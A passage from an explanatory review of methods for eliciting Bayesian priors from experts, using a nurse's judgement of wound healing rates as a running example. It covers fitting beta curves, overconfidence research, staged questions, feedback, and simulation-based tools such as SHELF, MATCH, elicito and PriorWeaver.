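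The hybrid method is more sensitive to errors in the bounds than the other two. If the nurse is overconfident and gives 45 and 75 as her lowest and highest values, all four intervals lie between them. Beta(9,6) has only 77 per cent of its probability in that range, but her answers must total 100, so she cannot assign the remaining 23 per cent to values outside it. Morris and colleagues avoid asking for values far out in the tails because experts find it hard to judge them without overconfidence.

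Method names also differ between sources. In MATCH's "hybrid" method, the expert gives a median and the probabilities of two outer intervals. Dstl calls much the same procedure the "probability method", but MATCH uses that name for a method in which the expert gives three probabilities and no median. A reader who sees that a study used the hybrid method still needs to look up which questions the experts were asked.

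### Fitting the curve

The analyst now has a few points and wants the beta curve that passes closest to them. The usual procedure is least squares. For the nurse's quartiles, the computer looks for the a and b that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(0.52) − 0.25)² + (F(0.60) − 0.50)² + (F(0.69) − 0.75)²

Here F is the cumulative curve of Beta(a,b). Each bracket is the gap between the probability the curve gives and the one the nurse stated. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling out and makes large gaps count for more. The table compares three candidates.

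| Curve | Probability below 0.52 | Below 0.60 | Below 0.69 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's answers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | |
| Beta(9,6) | 0.259 | 0.486 | 0.755 | 0.0003 |
| Beta(18,12) | 0.184 | 0.490 | 0.843 | 0.013 |
| Beta(8,7) | 0.455 | 0.692 | 0.892 | 0.099 |

As in the earlier comparison, Beta(18,12) is too narrow and Beta(8,7) lies too low. The sum is smallest for a curve very close to Beta(9.1, 6.1), so for practical purposes the answer is Beta(9,6).

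A beta curve has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and two of the nurse's three quartiles are generally enough to fix them. The third can then be used to check whether a beta curve fits her answers. SHELF's introductory guide gives an example with a modest misfit. Two experts agree on quartiles of 25, 30 and 40 per cent for a candidate's share of the vote, but the best-fitting beta curve gives a share below 25 per cent a probability of 0.283 instead of 0.25. The guide describes this fit as likely to be adequate.

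One spare answer is a weak check. An expert might think that the healing rate is either very close to 52 per cent or very close to 69, with equal chances. This expert's quartiles are 52 and 69, and any value between the two clusters will serve as the median, so 60 is a natural answer. The analyst would then fit the same single-humped curve as for the nurse, which peaks between the clusters, where this expert thinks the true rate almost certainly does not lie. Twenty chips on columns five points wide would reveal the two clusters, but columns ten points wide would hide them, because the expert would put ten chips on 50 to 60 and ten on 60 to 70.

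The roulette method gives more points to fit. The nurse's chips provide running totals at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, which leaves three to check the fit. A poor fit may still be due only to rounding to whole chips.

Soares and colleagues found that some health economists used other fitting procedures, including maximum likelihood and the method of moments. The second is simple enough to do by hand for a histogram. If every chip counts as lying in the middle of its column, the nurse's chips have a mean m of 0.61 and a variance v of 0.0154. The matching beta distribution has

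a + b = m(1−m)/v − 1

which comes to about 14.4. Since a is m times this total, the curve is about Beta(8.8, 5.6). Least squares gives almost the same one.

We can compare the three formats using a nurse whose belief is exactly Beta(9,6) and whose only error is rounding her answers.

| Format | Her answers | Fitted curve | Weight in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 52, 60 and 69 | Beta(9.1, 6.1) | 15 |
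| Roulette | 1, 3, 5, 6, 4 and 1 chips | Beta(8.8, 5.6) | 14 |
| Hybrid | 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent | Beta(10.3, 6.9) | 17 |

Rounding alone makes little difference here. If a real expert's answers in two formats produce very different curves, the cause is probably something else, such as a misunderstanding or a change in belief between the questions.

### Tails that nobody stated

All the nurse's quartiles lie between 52 and 69 per cent, so the probability of a healing rate below 30 per cent depends on the analyst's choice of curve. SHELF and MATCH can also fit a normal curve or a Student-t curve, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails. Fitted to the same quartiles, their default Student-t curve gives a probability of 3.6 per cent and Beta(9,6) gives 0.8 per cent, and the nurse's answers give no basis for choosing between them.

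More answers from the tails would help less than one might expect, because least squares measures the gaps in probability and the cumulative curve is almost flat there. The cumulative curve of Beta(9,6) rises by about five percentage points between 0.52 and 0.54, but only about one between 0.34 and 0.36. A fitted curve can therefore miss a tail value by two points on the healing scale and add little to the squared error, while the same miss near the middle would add much more.

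MATCH can pick the curve with the smallest sum of squares, but that curve may not suit the quantity. Rounding left the nurse's upper quartile slightly further from her median than her lower quartile, whereas Beta(9,6) is slightly skewed the other way. A log-normal curve has a longer right tail, so it fits her three numbers better than any beta curve, with a sum of squares nearly fifty times smaller. But it also gives a 0.7 per cent probability to a healing rate above 100 per cent. A beta curve is the better choice because the quantity is a proportion, and an error of about one percentage point in matching her quartiles is well within the precision of her answers.

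In SHELF, the available curves depend on the limits the analyst enters. With no limits, the software fits only normal and Student-t curves. With a lower limit, it also fits log-normal, log Student-t and gamma curves, and with both lower and upper limits, it fits the beta as well.

Since the nurse has said nothing about the tails, the facilitator should show her what the curve implies about them. Under Beta(9,6), the healing rate has a 5 per cent chance of being below 39 per cent and the same chance of being above 79 per cent. Dstl advises asking the expert to consider why the true value is unlikely to be that small or that large. If she can easily think of a reason only a third of wounds might heal, the curve is too narrow and she should revise her answers. Hahn, however, argues that it is probably impossible to tell whether the shape of a standard curve's tails reflects what a person believes.

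### From Winkler to SHELF and MATCH

These methods are decades old. Morris and colleagues cite a 1968 textbook by Raiffa for bisection and a 1987 article by Gore for roulette. Winkler published a comparison of ways to elicit priors in 1967. Hahn lists it among the early exceptions in a literature that came to concentrate on conjugate priors. The mathematical form of a conjugate prior matches the likelihood, as the beta's does for a proportion. This kept the arithmetic short, which mattered when computers were slow.

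By 1971, Staël von Holstein was deriving beta distributions from the medians and quartiles people gave. According to Hahn, he found signs that some participants were trying to describe distributions other than beta curves. Some may have been making mistakes, while others may have held beliefs that no beta curve could represent. Hahn argues that modern simulation methods have removed the computational reason for requiring a conjugate prior, so an analyst can now keep a histogram as it is.

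Two related tools now do most of the arithmetic. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software that O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. According to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should be able to carry out a competent elicitation. The software is written in R, a free programming language for statistics. The first version listed on R Observatory's *SHELF* page dates from July 2015, and the latest, 1.13.0, from April 2026.

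MATCH is a web page that runs an earlier version of SHELF's code, so users do not need to install R. It offers roulette, quartiles, tertiles, probabilities and its own version of the hybrid method. The facilitator and the expert can look at the same graph from different places, and a replay function shows how the expert arrived at the final answers. MATCH cannot combine separate distributions from several experts.

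The 2026 version of SHELF added an app that takes a group through the whole procedure, from individual judgements to the distribution that a rational outsider might hold after hearing everyone. Other SHELF apps handle pairs of related quantities and sets of proportions that must add up to one. Another lets an expert give separate distributions for different circumstances and combines these into a curve that may have several peaks. That would suit the expert who expects a healing rate near either 52 or 69 per cent, if the expert can say what the rate depends on, such as whether patients wear their compression bandages.

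## Can training, staged questions and feedback make up for missing statistical skill?

A facilitator can keep the direct methods and help the expert use them by training her beforehand, splitting a hard question into easier ones, or showing her the curve her answers produce.

### Training

Bojke and colleagues call training essential. At a minimum, they want the facilitator to explain what the experts must provide, outline the process and the questions, and set practice questions. They also suggest warning experts about likely biases. They admit that the evidence from health care is weak, although some studies in other fields suggest that training reduces anchoring and overconfidence.

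In *Experimental Investigation on the Elicitation of Subjective Distributions*, Barrera-Causil, Correa and Marmolejo-Ramos (2019) tested the effect of instructions on 59 undergraduates in Medellín, Colombia. A computer showed each student the same series of numbers and images, at half a second per item, and the students had to judge what percentage of the items were the number one. The program then elicited a distribution by asking about bets. If a student would pay up to 4 dollars for a bet that returns 10 if some statement is true, the program takes the student's probability for that statement to be 0.4. Before the betting, 25 students heard an explanation of the elicitation's purpose and steps, and the other 34 did not.

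The paper gives the true share as 23 per cent. The researchers took the median of each student's distribution and averaged the medians in each group. The average was 30 per cent for the instructed students and 42 per cent for the others, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.006). The instructions came after the series, so they could not have helped anyone observe it. The short explanation apparently helped people express what they had seen.

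But the stated share does not match the series described in the paper, which had ten ones, ten twos and six images. Ones made up 38 per cent of the 26 items, and images made up 23 per cent. If the students were judging the share of ones, those without instructions came closer to the truth, and the instructions did harm. If they were judging the share of images, the published conclusion stands, but the paper misdescribes the question.

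The second experiment makes the latter more likely. It used the same series with 33 new students, and the paper gives the true share of ones as 77 per cent, but that is the share of ones and twos together (20 of 26). The students' answers averaged just over 70 per cent, which would be a strange estimate of the ones alone. The timing is also inconsistent, because 26 items at half a second each take 13 seconds and the paper reports about a minute. With the materials this uncertain, the experiment is weak evidence for training.

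The second experiment compared the betting method with a graphical one. Fifteen students placed bets, and the other 18 marked a grid whose vertical scale had 11 phrases, from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain". The averages hardly differed, at 73 and 71 per cent. Barrera-Causil and colleagues call the betting method more precise because its medians clustered more tightly, with a median absolute deviation of 3 percentage points against 7.5. Extreme cases barely affect that measure, however, and two of the 15 betting students gave distributions so far off that the researchers called them illogical.

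Numerical background made no visible difference in the first experiment, though the groups were so small that a large effect could have gone undetected. The researchers sorted the instructed students' curves into three clusters. The cluster nearest to 23 per cent contained curves from two of the six students who had passed statistics, four of the 13 who had passed only mathematics, and one of the six who had passed neither.

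The comparisons between groups also used only the medians, and an expert can get the median right and still be badly overconfident. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) looked at how concentrated people's distributions were. They asked online participants questions such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. Participants set a slider for each range of minutes, with longer bars for likelier ranges. Before starting, participants did a practice item and a three-question quiz on what the bars meant. Of the 846 people who finished this training, 197 failed the quiz, despite having two tries at each question.

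The researchers analysed only people who had passed, but even they were overconfident, giving their favoured ranges on average about 10 percentage points too much probability. A good answer has to allow for both the variation among Philadelphia's commuters and the participant's own ignorance of Philadelphia. On average, people gave distributions slightly narrower than the real spread of values, which left no room for their ignorance. Participants who were told the true median placed their distributions more accurately but made them no narrower than everyone else's. The others had evidently not widened theirs to allow for not knowing the median.

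Training in how to use a tool therefore does not teach people how much to doubt themselves. Long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback can, according to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, but few people get such feedback in ordinary life. The nurse sees individual wounds heal, but nobody asks her for a range and then tells her the six-month figure. A facilitator could give her practice questions with known answers, though there is time for only a few in an afternoon.

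Some evidence suggests that a much shorter exercise helps. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge had people judge the probability of every interval in the whole range of possible answers, much as in the roulette method. When these people later gave ordinary 90 per cent ranges, they considered a broader span of values. But in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023), Hu and Simmons argue that design flaws in earlier studies make such results hard to interpret. They ran ten studies without these flaws, on predictions about sports and other people's preferences. Summarising the results in *Opportunities and Risks in Belief Distribution Elicitations*, Hu writes that building a distribution can sometimes make overconfidence worse.

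### Asking for an interval in stages

A facilitator might ask the nurse for a range that she is 80 per cent sure contains the true figure. She then has to find both ends at once and make the distance between them match a probability. Bojke and colleagues advise against this, because people asked for an interval in one step tend to think of a few salient possibilities. The nurse might recall a typical month and go a little to either side of it. Asking her about each end separately gives her a reason to think of the patients who did badly when she estimates the low end, and of different patients when she estimates the high end.

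In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) recount a 2004 study by Soll and Klayman in which people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80 per cent interval than when they gave two separate limits, each with 90 per cent confidence. The two requests are equivalent, since each limit leaves out 10 per cent. Some intervals were only 40 per cent as wide as they needed to be. In 2005, Teigen and Jørgensen had different people give the lower and upper limits, and the resulting interval was wider than when one person gave both.

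Even when the question is split, the expert still has to match a target probability, and people do this badly. Mandelkern and a co-author describe a study in which people gave 90 per cent intervals and then estimated how many of their intervals were right. On average, they said six in ten. They had some idea of how often they were right, but they could not produce intervals that met the 90 per cent target. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given interval contained the answer instead of producing an interval.

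The four-step format uses both ideas. The facilitator asks the nurse:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the figure could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true figure lies between your lowest and highest values?

In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step format on people working in their own fields. Two groups of epidemiologists and public health experts, 21 and 24 people, predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Over the three studies, 80 per cent intervals contained the true value 68.1 per cent of the time, much better than most earlier studies had found. In two of the studies, the four steps did better than a three-point format, in which experts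 gave a low, a high and a best value for a confidence level set in advance. The advantage was 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the fourth question may help a lot or hardly at all.

Experts who choose their own confidence levels give intervals that an analyst cannot compare directly. The usual remedy is to stretch or shrink each interval to a common level. If B is the best estimate, L and H are the limits and C is the stated confidence, the 80 per cent interval runs from

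B − (B−L) × 80/C to B + (H−B) × 80/C

Suppose the nurse answers 50, 70 and 60. If her belief is Beta(9,6), her confidence should be 57 per cent, and the formula gives an interval from 46 to 74. But under Beta(9,6) that interval has a probability of only about 74 per cent. The density falls towards the tails, so widening an interval by 40 per cent raises its probability by less than 40 per cent. An expert who knew her own beliefs perfectly would therefore look slightly overconfident after this adjustment. The four answers also don't determine how the remaining probability is split between the two tails, so the analyst has to assume a split before fitting a curve.

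Mandel and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask for the limits first, as protocols such as SHELF do. In three online experiments with 550 members of the public, some participants gave their best estimate first and others gave it last. The order had no reliable effect on the accuracy of the best estimates in eight of nine comparisons, or on the calibration of the intervals in any comparison. Asking for limits first is harmless, but it does not seem to be the reason staged questions work.

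These participants were also still overconfident. After adjustment to the 80 per cent level, their intervals contained the truth between 62 and 67 per cent of the time. Their stated confidence averaged about 75 per cent, so the adjustment was small and explains little of the shortfall. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) includes comments by the psychologist Jon Baron, who doubts that widening every expert's interval by a fixed factor, or any similar mathematical fix, will work consistently. He thinks some psychological techniques might help a lot.

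Staged questions also give people more chances to contradict themselves. In Mandel's first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or incoherent, for instance because the best estimate fell outside the limits. In the third, the researchers added reminders, moved the task to the start and screened participants more strictly, and the share fell to 11 per cent. A facilitator sitting with the nurse would notice such an error immediately.

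The confidence level requested also affects overconfidence. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90 per cent intervals were too narrow, 70 per cent intervals were about right and 50 per cent intervals were too wide. The range between the lower and upper quartiles is a 50 per cent interval, so an expert who understands quartiles may be less prone to overconfidence than one who has to name extreme values.

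### Showing the expert the fitted curve

Bojke and colleagues want facilitators to give feedback during the elicitation and let experts revise their answers afterwards. *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure built around this. The expert sees a fitted curve twice, once for her central estimate and once for her uncertainty about it.

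In the first step, the nurse would enter the lowest and highest values she expects and place chips on a grid between them. Each chip might stand for one clinic she knows, placed at the percentage of wounds that heal there. In the second step, a curve appears above the grid and changes with every chip. Once she has placed at least seven chips, she can accept the curve or keep adjusting it. The software keeps only the curve's mean, say 60 per cent. In the third step, she gives a reasonable lower and upper bound for that mean. In the fourth, she sees a new curve showing her uncertainty about the mean, and accepts it or changes her bounds. In the fifth, the analyst uses this second curve as the prior.

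The method is attractive because it separates variation from uncertainty without the expert needing to have either term explained. Her chips show how much she thinks clinics differ, and her bounds show how unsure she is of the average.

In the fourth step, the software fits the curve by a rule that the expert does not see. It makes a list of 120 numbers, with the mean entered 100 times and each bound ten times, and fits a normal curve that can lean to one side. If the bounds are equally far from the mean, the standard deviation of this list is √(20/120), or 0.41, times that distance, and a normal curve with that standard deviation has almost 99 per cent of its probability between the bounds. But the nurse was asked only for "reasonable" bounds. If she takes this to mean an 80 per cent range, her bounds under Beta(9,6) are 44 and 76 per cent. The fitted standard deviation is then about 6.5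 percentage points instead of 12.2, and the prior counts as much as data from about 55 patients instead of 15.

Veen and colleagues rely on the expert's approval to correct such errors, so it is crucial that she would notice them. They acknowledge that asking for two bounds may be too simple, and that fixing the mean first may anchor her later answers. In both cases they rely on showing her the curve, and on the researcher's explanation of it, to correct the problem.

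They ran three small tests. In the first, nine university-educated adults answered a sports question using versions of the first two steps. Of the seven who tried both forms of feedback, five preferred a curve that moved with every chip to one that appeared only after 20 chips. In the second, four experts at a staffing company predicted five business results, such as turnover and hourly margin. Several of their predictions came close to the company's budget, but the budget was itself a forecast, and the experts may have known it.

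Only the third test used the whole method and compared the experts' predictions with real results. Four regional directors at a financial institution predicted the average turnover per professional in the first quarter of 2016. The actual average was 2.29, after the researchers rescaled the figures to protect business secrets.

| Expert | Mean of prior | Standard deviation | Distance from 2.29, in standard deviations |
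|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

Veen and colleagues highlight the fourth expert, whose prior overlapped closely with the result. The other three priors look too narrow, which the hidden rule about the bounds would cause. But the figure of 2.29 was itself uncertain by about 0.10, and four people predicting one number can all be wrong for the same reason. The test had no comparison group that made predictions without feedback, so it can't show whether feedback improved them.

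### Approving a curve because it is there

All nine people in the first test said that the fitted curve represented their beliefs accurately. Three of them had also said, about at least one version of the software, that they did not understand what the chips meant. They may have moved chips around until the picture looked right, which requires no understanding of what a chip is worth. Or they may have approved a smooth, professional-looking curve because a computer had drawn it and they had nothing to compare it with. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they had no other measure of what the nine believed.

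Reviewing the curves at GlaxoSmithKline revealed the U-shaped ones, but an expert's approval is poor evidence that a curve has the right width. Hu and Simmons found that building a distribution can make people more confident. Seeing it drawn as a neat curve might do the same, although their studies did not test that.

A facilitator can make it harder for the nurse to approve a poor curve by asking her for a probability before showing it. Suppose she says there is about a one in five chance that fewer than half of wounds heal. The overconfident curve from the bounds of 44 and 76 puts that chance at 6 per cent. The facilitator can see the mismatch even if she would have noticed nothing wrong with the curve. The facilitator could also show her a wide and a narrow curve and ask which matches her beliefs. If she would accept either, her answers have not settled how much weight the prior should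 carry. She might find it easier still to judge groups of patients simulated from each curve (prior predictive checking), because she sees groups of patients at work.

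## Can the expert describe data instead of model parameters?

A nurse who cannot tell whether a curve is too wide may still know whether it would be odd for only four of her next 20 patients to heal. Joseph Kadane and colleagues argued in 1980 that experts should answer questions about observable quantities, meaning things they could see or count. In *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020), Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues make the same case, on the premise that experts understand their own data. A model's parameters may mean nothing to the expert, and the effect of a prior on the data can be hard to foresee, so she may accept a prior that implies data she would never expect.

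The link between a prior and data is the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of future data that a model and its prior imply together. If y stands for the data and θ for the parameter, it equals

p(y) = ∫ p(y given θ) p(θ) dθ

The model gives the probability of the data y for each possible parameter value θ, and the prior p(θ) gives the weights for averaging these probabilities. In predictive elicitation, the expert makes statements about y, and the analyst infers p(θ) from them.

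Kadane's team elicited priors for linear regression by asking experts about data instead of parameters. Suppose healing time in weeks equals α + β × wound area. A nurse may have no opinion about β, but she can say that a wound of 2 square centimetres typically takes 8 weeks to heal and one of 10 square centimetres takes 16. Her answers put the centre of the prior for β at one week per square centimetre and that for α at 6 weeks. A third question can check the model. If she says 18 weeks for a wound of 6 square centimetres, where the line gives 12, the analyst should question whether the relationship is linear before questioning her answers.

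Finding the spread takes more work. In the 1980 method, the expert also gives other quantiles of the outcome for each described case. Hahn explains that the analyst fits a multivariate Student-t distribution to these quantiles to find how uncertain the coefficients are and how they vary together. The number of questions grows with the number of predictors. According to Mikkola and colleagues, the method can handle at least four predictors, but not hundreds.

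In the doctoral thesis *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation*, Bockting (2026) notes that researchers generally recommend asking experts about observable quantities, but thinks it would be wrong to rule out questions about parameters. A researcher who has read several earlier trials may know a regression coefficient better than any individual outcome.

### One prediction is not enough

The easiest question about an observable outcome for the nurse to answer is "What is the chance that a new patient's wound will heal within six months?" She says 60 per cent. Under a beta prior, the predicted chance for one patient is the prior's mean, so her answer fits Beta(9,6), Beta(36,24) and Beta(0.9,0.6) equally well. The analyst therefore can't tell from it how much weight to give her opinion.

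Asking about a group helps if the group is large. The table shows the standard deviation of the number of patients who heal, for a nurse who is certain the rate is 0.60 and for two nurses who are less sure.

| Belief about the healing rate | Next 10 patients | Next 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 0.60 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| Beta(18,12) | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| Beta(9,6) | 1.9 | 13.1 |

With ten patients, chance alone produces most of the spread, and nobody could reliably express the difference between a spread of 1.8 and one of 1.9. With 100 patients, the beliefs are easy to tell apart, but a nurse who treats ten a month may find a group of 100 almost as abstract as a proportion.

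Another approach is to ask how she would react to data. The statistician I. J. Good called this the device of imaginary results. The facilitator says: "Suppose your next ten patients all heal. What chance would you now give the patient after them?" Let n be the weight of her prior in patients. Before the imagined data, her belief is worth 0.6n healed patients out of n. Ten more patients, all healed, make it 0.6n + 10 out of n + 10. If she answers 76 per cent, then

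(0.6n + 10) / (n + 10) = 0.76

which gives n = 15. Her prior is Beta(9,6), and she has mentioned neither a quartile nor a range.

The result is sensitive to small changes in her answer, however.

| Revised chance | Weight in patients | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | Beta(18,12) |
| 76% | 15 | Beta(9,6) |
| 80% | 10 | Beta(6,4) |
| 90% | 3.3 | Beta(2,1.3) |

Few people would say 76, and if the nurse rounds it to 80, her prior loses a third of its weight. *Elicitation of a beta prior for bayesian inference in clinical trials* points out that medical investigators can seldom be precise about such quantities, so we should expect rounding of this size.

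The facilitator can reduce the problem by choosing the imagined sample well. After a single healed patient, the correct answer would be 62.5 per cent, and rounding it to 62 or 63 gives a weight of 19 or 12 instead of 15. The calculation is least sensitive when the imagined sample is about as large as the weight of the prior, so ten patients is a reasonable choice for this nurse. But ten out of ten healing has a probability of only about 2 per cent under Beta(9,6), so she may start to wonder whether someone picked the easy cases. Eight out of ten would be more believable, but then answering 70 instead of the correct 68 would reduce the weight from 15 to 10.

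*A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* proposed a version of this approach for proportions and tested it on simulated answers containing errors. The approach appeared less sensitive to these errors than an earlier method by Chaloner and Duncan, but such a result depends on which errors are simulated. A more basic difficulty, which the simulation leaves out, is that the calculation requires the nurse to revise her opinion as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose her belief is Beta(9,6), but she moves only half as far as she should, to 68 per cent. The formula then gives her opinion a weight of 40 patients instead of 15, and the analyst would mistake her slowness to change her mind for extensive experience.

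### Sixteen imagined results

This kind of error can be detected only if the expert gives several answers. Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024), in *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, tried this idea with ten clinicians during a trial of an exercise programme for people recovering from stroke. The trial's 12 hospitals switched from usual care to the programme in stages, so any general change over time could look like an effect of the programme. The researchers therefore wanted a prior for how much the average distance patients walk in six minutes would change over one year under usual care.

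Two physicians and eight physical therapists took part. The researchers gave them no training in probability, to see where people got stuck. Each clinician gave a best guess of the change with no data, and then a new best guess for each of 15 imagined results. The results paired each sample size (10, 30 or 100 patients) with each average change (−30, −10, 0, 10 or 30 metres). Nobody had to state a range or a degree of confidence.

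The analysts assumed a normal prior, which makes the correct revised guess a weighted average of the prior mean and the imagined result, with more weight on the result as the sample grows. A computer searched for the prior mean and standard deviation that best fit all 16 answers. Since only those two numbers were unknown, the remaining gaps between the fitted and actual answers showed how consistent the clinician had been. Ouyang and colleagues consider this close to a definitive test of a prior, because experts who accept the data and the rules of probability but reject the resulting posterior did not really hold that prior.

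At first, the typical gap ranged from 1.2 metres for the most consistent clinician to 21.7 for the least. The standard deviations of their priors ranged from 0.2 metres for the most consistent to 118.6 for the least, who seems to have misunderstood the task. The most consistent clinician's guesses stayed close to zero whatever the data. Ouyang and colleagues question whether so much certainty could be justified, and stress that consistency is necessary for a credible prior but does not guarantee one.

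The clinicians then received written feedback explaining that a consistent answer lies between the guess made without data and the imagined result, and moves towards the result as the sample grows. Seven of them revised their answers. Of the five who had been least consistent, four reduced their typical gap to less than 4 metres. But the feedback had included the rule, so part of this improvement shows only that they could follow it.

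Ouyang and colleagues describe the revised priors as only modestly different, apart from that of the clinician who had misunderstood. This is fair for the means, but another clinician's standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 7.4 metres, which gives that prior about four times as much weight relative to the trial's data. The clinician who had been almost certain ended with a standard deviation that rounds to zero, so practically no trial result could change that prior.

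### Letting a computer search for the prior

The nurse's prior took one line of algebra because the beta distribution suits a proportion so well. For most models no such formula exists, and current methods search by simulation instead:

1. Start with a candidate prior.
2. Draw parameter values from it and use the model to simulate data.
3. Calculate from the simulated data whatever the expert was asked about, such as the median healing time for small wounds.
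4. Measure the mismatch with her answers.
5. Adjust the prior to reduce the mismatch, and repeat.

The analyst can change the model without inventing a new method, and the expert never has to see a parameter.

In the version by Hartmann and colleagues, the expert divides the possible outcomes into categories and gives a probability for each. The nurse might say how likely a wound is to heal in under 4 weeks, in 4 to 8 weeks, and so on. The method treats her answers as imprecise readings of her beliefs, scattered around the probabilities that the prior implies. The computer finds the prior that makes her answers most likely and estimates the amount of scatter. If even the best prior leaves a lot of scatter, either her answers are unreliable or the model cannot represent what she knows.

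Five doctoral students in computer science tried both approaches with a model of human growth, a subject everyone knows something about. They gave probabilities for six ranges of male height at birth and at 2.5, 10 and 17.5 years, and they also gave priors directly for the model's six parameters. All five said they were more comfortable with the questions about height and more confident in the resulting priors.

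The article compares one student's priors with values that earlier researchers obtained from real measurements. For height at around the age of the adolescent growth spurt, the measured value was 162.9 centimetres. The prior from the height questions had a mean of 162.8, while the prior the student gave directly had a mean of 129.1. The height questions did worse for one of the growth-rate parameters. The measured value was 1.2, but they led to a prior with a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, which was both wrong and too narrow. The student's direct prior had a mean of exactly 1.2, probably by luck, since the student had given the same prior for another rate whose measured value was 0.1.

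The free Python package *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) now handles the whole procedure and accepts statements about data, parameters, or both. The analyst supplies the model and the expert's statements, then chooses how to measure the mismatch between them and how much weight to give each statement.

Bockting's thesis reports the tests behind the package, none of which involved a real expert. The researchers picked a "true" prior, calculated the answers a perfect expert with that prior would give, and checked whether the method could recover the prior from those answers. It generally could, so the arithmetic generally works, but the tests don't show whether people can answer the questions. The first version took 30 to 90 minutes per prior on ordinary processors. A later, more flexible version took 7 to 15 minutes on graphics processors, which is still a long time for an expert to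 wait to see what her answers imply. Bockting also warns that if the answers contain too little information, the first version returns the random values the search started from, which an analyst who ran it only once might not notice.

### When several priors fit equally well

A close match between the simulated data and the expert's answers does not mean that the computer has found her prior. Suppose the nurse says that the next patient's wound should take about 12 weeks to heal, with a standard deviation of 5 weeks. Those 5 weeks combine the variation between patients with her uncertainty about the true average. If both follow normal curves, their variances add up:

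5² = (spread between patients)² + (uncertainty about the average)²

A spread of 4.8 weeks and an uncertainty of 1.4 satisfy this equation, and so do a spread of 3 and an uncertainty of 4. The two pairs give the same predictions for the next patient, but the first prior for the average carries as much weight as data from about 12 patients, and the second as much as data from half a patient. The nurse's statement fits both pairs exactly, so no amount of computing can show which is right.

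Bockting and Bürkner ran into this problem in one of their own examples. The imaginary expert gave quartiles for the outcome in each of three groups, and quartiles for R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. With normal and half-normal priors, five runs from different starting points produced nearly the same priors. When the analysts dropped the assumption about the shape of the priors, all five runs still reproduced the expert's quartiles, but the priors differed in width, though their centres were stable. As in the nurse's case, the expert's answers did not determine how much weight the expert's opinion should have.

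Bockting and Bürkner recommend running the search several times and reviewing the resulting priors with the expert. If she finds some of them absurd, the analyst needs to ask more questions. If she finds all of them plausible, the analyst can pick one or average them. Bockting also mentions Manderson and Goudie's remedy of preferring the widest of the priors that fit, which at least avoids crediting the expert with confidence she never expressed.

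The ambiguity may not be a defect. Bockting cites Winkler's 1967 view that a person has a set of equally valid priors rather than a single true one. The analyst still has to choose among them, and in the nurse's case the choice is between 12 patients and half a patient.

Extra questions can narrow the set, but the informative ones tend to be harder to answer. R² helped in the example because it separates variation that the model explains from variation that it doesn't, but few nurses have an opinion about R². Asking about the average healing time of the next 100 patients would help with the nurse's prior in much the same way, because differences between individuals largely cancel out in an average that large.

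### Checking a prior against simulated patients

An expert can also check a finished prior by looking at data simulated from it. In this prior predictive check, the software repeatedly draws a parameter value from the prior and uses it to simulate a dataset, and the expert says whether the results are believable. This quickly exposes gross errors, such as negative incomes or exam scores above 100. Some methods instead derive the prior from the expert's choices between simulated datasets.

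Errors in the width of a prior are harder to see, and the nurse's own experience may mislead her. Her real monthly groups of ten patients all came from a population with one healing rate, so they differed mainly by chance. In a check of Beta(9,6), each simulated group has its own healing rate. Three or fewer patients heal in about 11 per cent of the simulated groups, but in only about 5 per cent of her real months if the true rate is 0.60. She may well object that the simulated months vary too much, and the facilitator might then narrow a prior that was correct. It would be better to ask her whether each group could have come from some clinic like hers, given that she does not know the true rate.

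### PriorWeaver

An expert can make up data herself instead of judging simulated data. *PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that derives priors from an example dataset the user builds.

In one of the paper's examples, a social scientist wants priors for a model that predicts income from age and years of education. She starts with a histogram for each variable and clicks to add people, such as several between 25 and 55 years old. She then links these values into complete cases, such as a young graduate with a modest salary. She does this on a chart with one vertical axis per variable, where each person is a line crossing every axis. She can also select a range on each axis and have the software generate people who fit. Scatterplots show how any two variables relate.

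When the user asks for priors, the software discards incomplete cases and draws 100 new datasets, each of 50 rows picked at random from hers, with repeats allowed. It fits the model to each dataset, which gives 100 estimates of each coefficient, and chooses the best-fitting curve from nine families as its prior. It then draws ten sets of coefficients from the priors and uses each set to predict incomes for 100 simulated people. The software displays these predictions so the user can compare them with the incomes she entered. If some are negative, she can add older people with little education and low but positive earnings, and try again.

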